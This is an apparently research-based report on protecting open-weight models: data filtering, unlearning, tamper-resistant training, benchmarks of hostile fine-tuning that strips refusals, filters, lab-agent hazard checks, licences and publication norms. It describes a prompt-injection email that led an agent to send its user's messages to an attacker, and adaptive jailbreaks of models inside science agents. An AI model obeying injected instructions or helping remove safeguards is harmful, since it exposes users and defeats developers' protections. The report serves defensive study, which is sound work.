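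Hacking is a particularly awkward case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers, among other subjects, and their models became worse at predicting such papers. That doesn't show that the models couldn't break into a computer. A capable programmer can learn to find flaws by practising on software, much as GLM-5.3 did. Removing everything that contributes to the skill might mean removing much of programming, which would make the model useless to defenders too. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap so heavily.

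The most discouraging result for large models comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss, on which researchers found one version of data filtering ineffective, as Casper and colleagues report. They take this as a sign that success may depend on the details of the filter. We can't be more definite because developers rarely publish how much material they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. The filter may have been too narrow, or a model of that size may have pieced the knowledge together from what remained. A narrow filter would be fairly easy to correct, but a model's ability to piece the knowledge together would cast doubt on filtering for all the models that people worry about most.

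### The experiment that is missing

No public study has yet combined a large model, a realistic task and an attacker who has to find the data. To run one, a developer or a government institute would train two otherwise identical models of perhaps 100 billion parameters, one of them without any data on a chosen subject. Smaller pairs of models would show how the result changes with size. The subject, perhaps an obscure industrial process, should be harmless but as specialised as weapons work, and some of the best material on it should be privately held.

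Independent teams would then receive the weights and a budget. Some would have to gather their own material from public sources, while others would get a collection prepared by experts. Each team would also try giving the model search tools without retraining it. The organisers would count every expense, including the experts' time, and publish the filter's settings so that a failure could be traced to its cause. To judge success, they would ask novices to do practical tasks with the restored model and compare their results with those of novices who used the unfiltered model or an ordinary search engine.

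If the teams with public material caught up for a few thousand dollars, filtering would provide little more than a short delay. If only the teams with the private collection caught up, that would be a strong reason to filter models and guard data together. The main obstacle is the cost of the second large model, which its developer would have no commercial reason to build.

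## Can a model be trained to resist modification?

Filtering training data helps only before a model is trained. After that, the developer has to change the model's weights before release in a way that survives later changes by other people. Researchers have tried refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training. More recently, some have tried to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of the model, so that the developer can delete that part and publish the rest.

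### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training gives substantial protection as long as nobody changes the model's weights, but it doesn't remove the model's dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to erase that knowledge. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alters the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it calculates between input and output. When the model processes dangerous text, RMU pushes these numbers in a random direction so that they carry little usable information into later calculations. When the model processes ordinary text, RMU keeps them close to their original values.

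Neither safeguard lasts long against someone with the weights. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the best methods of both kinds within dozens of steps. An experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggests why unlearning is so fragile. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons fell from 83% to 42% (guessing would score 25%). They then fine-tuned the model on general instructions with the life-science material removed, and its score rose back to 79%. The model could hardly have learned the answers from that data, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

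### How TAR works

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards hard to undo. The best-known example is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. A training program then attacks the model over many rounds (750 in the main experiments). In each round, the program fine-tunes copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measures how well the copies handle the dangerous subject. It then adjusts the original model's weights so that a similar attack would achieve less, and also trains the model on ordinary text to keep it useful.

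In symbols, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

*λ*₁ × E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ × *R*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack. *T* is a loss that is low when the attacked copy fails at the dangerous subject, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. *R* is a loss that is low when the model, before any attack, still does well on ordinary text. It combines the usual error in predicting words with a penalty for hidden states that drift from the values they had before this training. The two *λ*s set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biosecurity, the researchers gave resistance four times the weight of usefulness.

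The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. When the researchers chose it to make the attacked copy's predictions as wrong as possible, the simulated attacker did very badly for the first few steps and then quickly recovered. They had more success with a loss that rewards uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next words. With that loss, the training eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

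Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Without protection, the model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. They ran 26 different attacks on the protected model, most of them 500 steps long, and it averaged 35.2% afterwards. Attacks brought models protected by four other methods back up to between 61% and 66%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

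TAR lowered scores on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, so the paper's claim that it preserves harmless abilities is somewhat overstated. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones, a limitation they thought later work could easily address. But later outside tests have found safeguards of this type easier to undo than their inventors reported, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, caution against relying too heavily on them in their current state.

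### What independent testers found

Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence in March 2026 and found that outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. TAR's inventors claimed only hundreds of steps. The more serious problem is that defences often withstand the attacks their inventors tried but fail against others.

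Several hundred steps is also very little work. Even the 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $200 by the higher of two estimates, from the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

The broadest outside test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its general ability, and they weakened the safeguards of all 21.

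The researchers scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Under the most damaging attack, every model scored above 0.74. Tampering doesn't fully explain these scores, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before it was altered. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter in preliminary tests.

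The test covered only safeguards that make a model refuse, so it doesn't show how well TAR protects biosecurity knowledge. The researchers also don't treat the result as an argument against releasing models openly. Sirisha Rambhatla, whose laboratory led the work, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open models "remain essential to AI research and accountability".

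### Why inventors and outsiders get different results

Developers usually test a defence against the attacker they designed it for, who is often weak, so the results can make the defence look more effective than it is. Hossain and colleagues showed this by tuning a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. On one model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher on every model they tried, however they tuned Booster.

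Such defences may still prevent accidents. A defence called CRL reduced the average harmfulness score after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, a modest benefit for a hospital adapting a model to its own records. It made no difference to the average score under deliberate attack.

Whether a defence holds also depends on the attack's settings, such as how much each step changes the weights, and an attacker needs to find only one setting that breaks it. Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic search of 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. A developer who tests only a handful of settings can easily miss the one that breaks the defence. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider variety of attacks, or for longer, might produce stronger safeguards, but that there may be a fundamental limit to how much of what a model has learned can be removed.

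A model can appear to resist modification because it has been damaged. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could achieve strong resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. When Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model published by its inventors, its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on a demanding test of general ability, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of the loss came from ignoring the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences reduced Llama models' scores to between 7% and 9%. Part of the apparent resistance may therefore be a general inability to give good answers.

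The same mistake can make an attack look more effective than it is. With no limit on the damage allowed, one attack made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model look very harmful but cut its general score from 59% to 18%. A model that degraded would be of little use to someone trying to cause harm.

### Knowledge that the developer can remove

If dangerous knowledge is spread through the whole model, a developer can't delete it without harming the model's other abilities. Several teams have therefore tried to confine it to weights that the developer can delete. The developer could then publish the version without those weights and keep the full version for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers.

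Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer, and articles labelled as biology could change only those weights. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

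Restoring the model's normal ability in biology then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. Models trained on filtered data took 325 to 350 steps, so deleting the reserved weights was about as durable as filtering the data. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training.

Its main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some of the data is labelled badly. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The resulting model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million Spanish tokens.

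Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The developer can keep any combination of the four, so one training run yields 16 possible versions, whereas filtering requires a new run for each. When half the training data had no labels, the model without its modules was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. This is a clear improvement, but it still leaves an attacker with a good start. They also don't know whether later stages, such as refusal training, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

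Both methods require training the model from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished models, using a common design called a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses a few of many small networks, or experts, to process each token. The team added eight new experts to each layer and continued training so that dangerous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones. They then removed the new experts and used a light round of RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remained.

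On Qwen3.5, the full version scored 80.8% on the biosecurity test and the public version 32.4%. Their general knowledge scores differed by less than 3 points, which is the change reported in the paper's summary. The public version scored about 5 points lower on general knowledge than the original model, with most of the loss in biology and health.

Removing the experts did only part of the work. Without the round of RMU, the model still scored 62.9%, so a good deal of the knowledge had stayed in the old weights. The benefit of removal shows more clearly after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning:

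| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biosecurity score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts removed and RMU applied, then fine-tuned | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts put back, which the team then removed again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 42.8% applies to fine-tuning that the developer does before release. The new experts absorb much of the returning knowledge, and the developer then deletes them. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is the better guide to what happens after release. Even that figure is probably too optimistic for a deliberate attack, because the fine-tuning used general instructions with the life-science material removed.

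The developer would also need to guard the removed part carefully. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back into the cleaned model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without further training. If a vetted user leaked that part, anyone with the public version could do the same. A developer could reduce this risk by letting vetted users work with the full version only on its own servers.

### What a credible test would require

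The evidence for removable knowledge comes from the methods' inventors, as the early evidence for TAR did. A more convincing test would give the weights to an independent team that knows how the defence works and has time to adapt to it. The team would fine-tune the exact version the public would receive, using both relevant material and harmless data. It would also need to try forms of tampering that the inventors had not prepared for, and search widely for the most effective settings. Casper and colleagues say that no existing toolkit covers the whole range.

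The team should run the same attacks on an unprotected copy of the model to show how much resistance the defence added. It should measure the model's general ability before and after adding the defence, and again after each attack. For each attack, it should report the number of steps, the tokens, computing, money and working time used, and the skill required. The team could publish these figures but, to avoid helping attackers, share the details of its methods only with developers and trusted researchers.

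The developer should also say in advance what level of resistance would justify release. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of training steps take little compute. A defence could therefore outperform all others on a benchmark and still be too weak to affect the decision to release the model.

Developers have so far published few results from hostile fine-tuning carried out before release. Casper and colleagues surveyed the leading open-weight models and knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published any.

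## Do filters, licences and hosting rules restrain users?

Developers cannot yet make a model's weights resist modification for long, so many also rely on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, hazard checks, licence terms and the rules of the site that hosts the files. How well these work depends mainly on the user. A careless user does harm by accident or out of ignorance. A law-abiding user follows a rule once they know about it. A determined user intends harm and will try to get round the safeguards.

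Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, similarly distinguishes reckless use from misuse. It suggests that deliberate misuse may call for public measures beyond the AI industry, such as security rules for biological laboratories.

### Filters and the people who run them

An input filter checks a user's request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Using both makes sense because an innocent-looking request can lead to an answer that breaks the rules. Many filters are small AI models trained to recognise unwanted text.

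Suppose a company builds a homework helper for teenagers on an open-weight model. It doesn't want the helper to discuss methods of self-harm and would lose customers after an incident, so it has every reason to install a filter and keep it running. The teenagers use the helper through the company's website and can't switch the filter off. They may still find a wording that gets past it, but most won't try. Here the filter protects careless and law-abiding users well, and a determined user has to work harder to get past it.

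Filters are even more useful when the user wants the protection. An AI agent that handles someone's email may open a message containing hidden instructions from an attacker. François and colleagues cite a demonstration in which one such email made Proxy, an agent from the company Convergence, summarise its user's messages and send them to the attacker. Proxy had no defences. OpenAI's agent Operator had a filter for such messages and asked for the user's approval before important actions, such as sending email. Approval requests are a nuisance, but users have good reason to accept them because they help protect the users themselves.

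Someone who downloads a model to do harm has no reason to use the filter and can leave it out. Partnership on AI notes the same weakness in watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made. The software adds the pattern as the model generates text, so a user can run the model without that step.

Filters cause problems even for cooperative companies. A strict threshold blocks harmless text, and a loose one lets harmful text through. Early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay" as more toxic, because those words had often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. Filters also slow down answers and take up memory, which matters on a cheap phone. François and colleagues suggest running a small, fast filter while people use the service and a larger, slower one afterwards to check the records for problems.

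### Open safety tools

To build a traditional filter, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the filter learns to imitate their decisions. It never receives the policy the labellers followed. If the policy changes, the filter may need new examples and another round of training, which a small organisation can seldom afford.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that OpenAI fine-tuned from gpt-oss and released. Each model takes a written policy along with the text to be judged, then returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy about posts on cheating and later change it without retraining the model. The developer decides whether and how to act on the verdict.

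OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it takes a lot of time and computing power. With its own internal tool of the same kind, the company often uses small classifiers first to pick out the content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches, which a charity running a helpline would find hard to match.

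Tests suggest that following a custom policy is still difficult for AI models. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a policy and a conversation and asked which rules the conversation had broken. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. In the simplest policies, each rule stands alone. Harder ones add exceptions and conditions, and the hardest express the rules in invented terms that could not have appeared in any model's training data. GPT-5.5 did best but named exactly the right set of rules in only 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

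That standard is stricter than most companies need. A filter that detects two out of three broken rules would fail the test but could still block the conversation. *SafePro* (2026) runs a more practical test of whether filters can recognise unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, given a policy written for the purpose, had a detection accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, which uses fixed categories of harm. The flexible approach is clearly better here, but a company that relied on it alone would miss many unsafe instructions.

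An open filter is also an open model, so people can use it for purposes other than filtering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* acknowledges that someone could run the filter as a chatbot, which is not its intended use, and gives results from safety tests of that use. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to make the filter, so it relied on its earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss for those dangers.

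ROOST, the non-profit group that helped OpenAI test the model, began in February 2025 with $28 million in funding. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* describes three kinds of free tool. Osprey lets a platform write rules that detect abuse as it happens, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop gives human moderators a place to review difficult cases. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, organisations can run Coop on their own servers. The third is a library of open safety models, which now includes contributions from OpenAI, Mistral and Roblox.

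ROOST says that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky. That figure measures how much the software is used, not how much abuse it stops. In November 2026 ROOST launched an independent study of how accurately existing tools detect images of child sexual abuse.

Most of this work protects online platforms regardless of what software a user has at home, so it can restrain even determined users of open models to some extent. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate on a private computer usually wants others to see it, and a social network can catch the image when they post it. The same tools don't stop someone who wants instructions for making a poison, because that person can keep the answer private.

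### Hazard checks in laboratory agents

A laboratory agent is a language model connected to scientific software and sometimes to equipment. It can look up papers, plan an experiment and send instructions to a robot. The developer can put a check at any of these steps, which gives more chances to catch a problem than a single filter on the final answer.

ChemCrow was one of the first such agents. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, and the agent planned the making of an insect repellent and three catalysts, which an IBM robot then carried out. They built in three safety tools:

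| Tool | What it checks | When it runs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-chemical check | Whether a molecule is on international lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients | Automatically, when a user asks how to make a molecule or asks the agent to make it | The agent stops at once if it finds a match |
| Explosives check | Whether a public database classes the molecule as explosive | Automatically, when a user asks how to make it | The user gets a warning or an error |
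| Safety summary | Dangers to the operator and the environment, general hazards and legal controls | When the agent needs safety information | The user gets advice on handling |

ChemCrow also prompts the user for permission before it starts the robot. This is a sensible precaution against the agent's mistakes, but it can't stop a user who wants a dangerous result.

Coscientist, another agent from 2023, has a different kind of protection. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave GPT-4 four commands, for searching the web, running code, reading equipment manuals and carrying out experiments. It designed two well-known kinds of chemical reaction and wrote the program for a liquid-dispensing machine. When the program failed because of a wrong command, Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it. People moved the plates by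 hand but made none of the decisions. The system ran its calculations in an isolated container, which protects the user's computer from unexpected actions but does not protect anyone the experiment might harm.

ChemCrow's check against official lists should catch a careless student who asks for a known weapon ingredient without realising what it is. But it would miss new molecules, such as those the drug-discovery program at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals produced, because they aren't on any list. Bran and colleagues also published a version of ChemCrow's code, as researchers normally should, and anyone who runs the code can edit it. The check is therefore a poor defence against a competent chemist with bad intentions.

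Lists also miss hazards that arise from the procedure. *Risks of AI scientists* notes that an agent can follow every step correctly and still produce toxic gas. An experienced chemist would often foresee this, but an agent may not. Making an illegal drug can also involve steps that are each harmless, like the instalments in the banking example of François and colleagues.

Giving a model chemistry tools doesn't seem to improve its knowledge of safety much. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) compared two OpenAI models with and without ChemCrow's tools on questions about laboratory hazards. The tools brought no significant improvement. Scores fell slightly on written multiple-choice questions and rose slightly on realistic scenarios. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 32 newer models that work with both images and text, including three built to control robots. On average, they scored 32.0% lower on safety in professional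 laboratory scenarios than on general multiple-choice questions. Part of that drop may come from the change in question format, since writing an answer is usually harder than choosing one.

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four OpenAI models 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful. They tested each model alone and inside five scientific agents. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and only the instructions, tools and other software around it differed.

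When the researchers submitted the requests as written, GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2% of them in at least one of three attempts. The figure rose to 20% inside an agent called ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. Two other agents, CACTUS and STELLA, made little or no difference. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, did much better, and none of the five agents made it more likely to answer a direct request.

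The researchers then used an automated attack that adapts its requests to the model's earlier replies. This time the newest model was affected too:

| Model | Harmful answers from the model alone | Harmful answers inside the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8% to 30% |

These are closed models, so nobody had tampered with them. A laboratory that builds an agent around a model that refuses harmful requests can weaken those refusals without meaning to, and then publish the agent. Developers therefore need to test the finished agent, and retest it after changing the model, the instructions or the tools.

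The figures call for caution because Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether an answer was harmful, and no chemist checked whether the advice would have worked. They ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost, and they don't know which part of an agent causes the problem. The test measured whether the whole agent refused, so it doesn't show how well a dedicated check like ChemCrow's performs. On GPT-5.2, the CACTUS agent reduced harmful answers under the adaptive attack by 20 percentage points, which suggests that a well-designed agent could be safer than the model inside it.

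Better designs are mostly still proposals. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) outlines a conceptual defence with three layers: constant automated attacks to find weaknesses, a safety agent that protects messages between other agents, and controls at the system's outer boundary. All three would depend on the operator keeping them switched on.

A more robust check may be possible when a plan becomes a physical experiment. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss AI scientists, agents that can form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out whole projects with little supervision. They expect these agents to make ideas almost free, so that the main constraint on research becomes the cost of testing them. If they are right, many agents will need outside laboratories and suppliers. A company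 that rents out robots or sells chemicals can check an order whichever agent wrote it, and the customer can't remove that check. Such checks would apply to some determined users, but not to one with a private laboratory and a stock of materials.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued for behavioural-use licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). The best-known are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The image generator Stable Diffusion first appeared under a RAIL licence that, among other things, forbids people to use the model to defame or harass others.

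Stable Diffusion's licence requires anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same use restrictions on recipients. If an artist fine-tunes the model to draw in a certain style and posts the result, people who download it are also barred from using it for harassment.

Licence terms reach later users only if everyone who shares the tool passes them on. If somebody reposts the artist's version without the licence, that person has broken the terms, but the next user may never learn that there were any. Even a law-abiding user can then break them unknowingly.

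Partnership on AI points out that normally only the owner of the rights, or someone acting for them, can enforce a licence. A woman harassed with images from an open model can't sue for breach of the model's licence, even though it has a clause meant to protect people like her. The developer could sue, but lawsuits are expensive, and a developer such as a university laboratory has little to gain from one. Partnership on AI suggests that somebody may need to create a fund to pay for enforcement.

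It is also doubtful whether a developer would win a lawsuit to enforce its licence. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because it covers human expression and a training program sets the weights automatically. If the developer owns no copyright in them, it is unclear what the licence gives permission to do. A contract might still bind a person who clicked "I agree" before downloading, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone who got the file elsewhere.

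A licence can do little against a powerful user, as Meta's experience shows. The company's Llama licence prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said any such use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model, and suing a foreign army was hardly practical. Özcan and colleagues, who describe the use as alleged, conclude that governments should worry more about who can get a model's weights than about its licence terms.

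Licences don't restrain armies or criminals, but they can restrain hospitals and large companies, which have lawyers who read the terms, reputations to protect and assets that a court could seize. These organisations will probably avoid a forbidden use even if the tool's developer is unlikely to sue. A clear list of prohibited uses can also alert a careless developer building on the tool to a danger they hadn't considered. But the users who obey a licence are usually the ones who would have done the least harm without it.

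Partnership on AI warns that restrictive licence terms may also lead people to choose a less restricted model. If the restricted model was the safer one, the licence would make things worse by reducing use of, and investment in, the safest models.

### Why the makers of a deepfake tool felt unable to control it

Many open-source developers object to restrictions on principle. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

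The contributors strongly valued what free-software developers call "freedom zero", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Many also thought the technology was neutral, so responsibility for a harmful video lay with the person who made it. They believed deepfake software was inevitable and that someone else would carry on if they stopped working on it. Because of these beliefs, they felt they could do little about misuse, even when they disapproved of it.

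Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by how software is built from harm caused by how people use it. Open code helps with the first kind. If a face-swapping program works badly on dark skin, outsiders can find the cause and fix it. But openness does not give developers similar control over a user who makes a pornographic video of a former partner, because the program is working as designed.

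The developers were right that they couldn't recall their code, but the belief that misuse was inevitable seems too strong. A project can still decide which features to build, whom to help and how easy to make the software for beginners. These choices wouldn't stop an expert, but they could discourage people who would lose interest in an awkward tool.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) discuss the military use of research and think that researchers lack authority more than awareness. They argue that ethics statements and similar documents let everyone involved show concern without giving anyone the power to say no. They want institutions to have a formal veto over the transfer and use of research. A committee could use the veto only for reasons set out in advance, such as a credible plan to use the work in a weapon, and the other side could appeal.

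They support this with a small mathematical model in which responsibility weakens as more organisations become involved. If *n* is the number of organisations and *α* the chance that each link in the chain cooperates, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

*α*ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

With six organisations and a 95% chance at each link, the share is about 13%. With a veto it is 100%, but only because the model assumes so, which means the formula is not evidence for the argument. A veto could stop a university from signing a contract with an arms company, but it would do little to stop the same company from downloading a model the university had already published. To prevent that, the committee would have to consider the publication itself, which Sahoo and colleagues say a veto should not cover.

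### What hosting sites can do

Most people get open models from a few large websites, so a hosting site is a natural place for rules. It can ask users to log in and accept a licence before they download a model. It can also remove models that break its rules, suspend the people who uploaded them, or leave a model online but keep it out of search results.

Requiring users to log in and accept a licence can restrain careless and law-abiding users, because it makes them notice the terms. Their agreement also gives the developer a stronger legal claim. If the developer approves each request as well, it can turn away people who won't identify themselves. But a determined user can give false details or wait for the model to leak, as the first LLaMA model did.

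Removing models from hosting sites works somewhat differently, because it acts on the people who publish them. Partnership on AI observes that hosts enforce their rules through user accounts, which gives them more power over uploaders than over downloaders. Power over uploaders is useful because casual users depend on what skilled people upload.

A host that also runs the model on its own servers can control how people use it, much as the developer of a closed model can. For downloaded files, the host has to rely on reports from other people.

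Partnership on AI recommends a clear complaints procedure, with forms that let moderators handle many complaints. It also suggests that hosts publish a list of the licences they are willing to enforce. Many licences are too vague to enforce. A moderator can fairly easily decide whether a model produces sexual images of a named person, but would struggle to decide whether someone's use of a language model "harms society".

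Hosts could also review models before they go online. This would close the gap between publication and removal, during which anyone can make a copy. But developers often upload new versions of unfinished work, and reviewing each one would slow them down. A host that had to approve each model might also become responsible for its contents, as a publisher is, and few hosts would want that.

The number of models is another obstacle. According to François and colleagues, Hugging Face had 160,000 repositories for generative AI models in January 2023 and 1.57 million by November 2024. No staff could read the documents for all of them, let alone test the models. A host could reserve the review for the most capable models and those whose descriptions advertise a harmful purpose. Hugging Face already hosts models without safeguards, and these are a harder case because security researchers use some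 of them to test defences.

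## Do ethics statements and peer review change what researchers build?

Licences and hosting rules apply to tools that already exist. The research community's norms could influence projects earlier, leading researchers to collect different data, add a safeguard or drop a risky project. In AI, the large conferences set many of these norms, because acceptance there brings a paper attention and prestige.

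### From impact statement to checklist

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's largest AI conferences, began to require a statement of broader impact in every paper, covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the requirement didn't apply to them. Reviewers could also flag a paper on ethical grounds. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics advisers examined 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic datasets.

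The compulsory statement lasted one year before the organisers replaced it in 2021 with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers built the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions early. They also planned to tell reviewers not to penalise papers for an honest "no".

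In 2022, the NeurIPS checklist mentioned restricted access to models only as advice, under a question about harm to society. It now has a separate "Safeguards" question about the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. For risky models, the guidelines suggest usage rules, limits on access or safety filters.

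The answers can be thin, like the "not applicable" in the paper on multimodal cultural safety. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) answered "yes" for about 1,900 language models, the largest with 77 million parameters. They explained that the training text was public and already filtered, that the models were "too small for dual-use capabilities", and that the code was for analysing results rather than running models as a service. This sensibly explains why the release is harmless, but it hardly describes a safeguard, so "not applicable" would have fitted about as well.

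Neither team had anything very dangerous to release, which is probably true of most papers. But the developer of a risky model could also truthfully answer "yes" by pointing to a licence that malicious users will ignore, because the question is whether the paper describes safeguards, not whether they work.

Partnership on AI gives more help with deciding what to publish and when. Its publication norms contain six recommendations for researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. The recommendations treat openness as a spectrum. A team can publish a finding but withhold the model, delay publication until a defence exists, or announce a release date in advance so that others can prepare. Under this guidance, researchers imagine that a year from now they regret publishing and work out why, then do the same for not publishing. They also estimate how soon another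 group would make the same discovery.

A team that follows these norms alone may put itself at a disadvantage. If it withholds its data, a conference that requires public data may reject its paper. If it delays publication, a rival may get the credit. Partnership on AI suggests that the team could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would let it prove later what the unpublished paper contained. This would help the team claim credit for the discovery, but it would not stop a rival from gaining a commercial advantage in the meantime.

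### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. One paper in ten effectively opted out, and a quarter of theory papers did. Authors used 4.6 positive words per statement and 3.6 negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. "Privacy" appeared 403 times in the whole collection and "malicious" 113 times, which suggests that deliberate misuse was not most authors' main concern.

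A few authors took their ethics statements very seriously. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors contributed mainly by analysing these problems.

Most researchers had little reason to put much effort into these statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, surveyed researchers about the broader impact requirement. Of those who had submitted a paper, more than three-quarters believed that reviewers had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Just under half had spent less than an hour on theirs.

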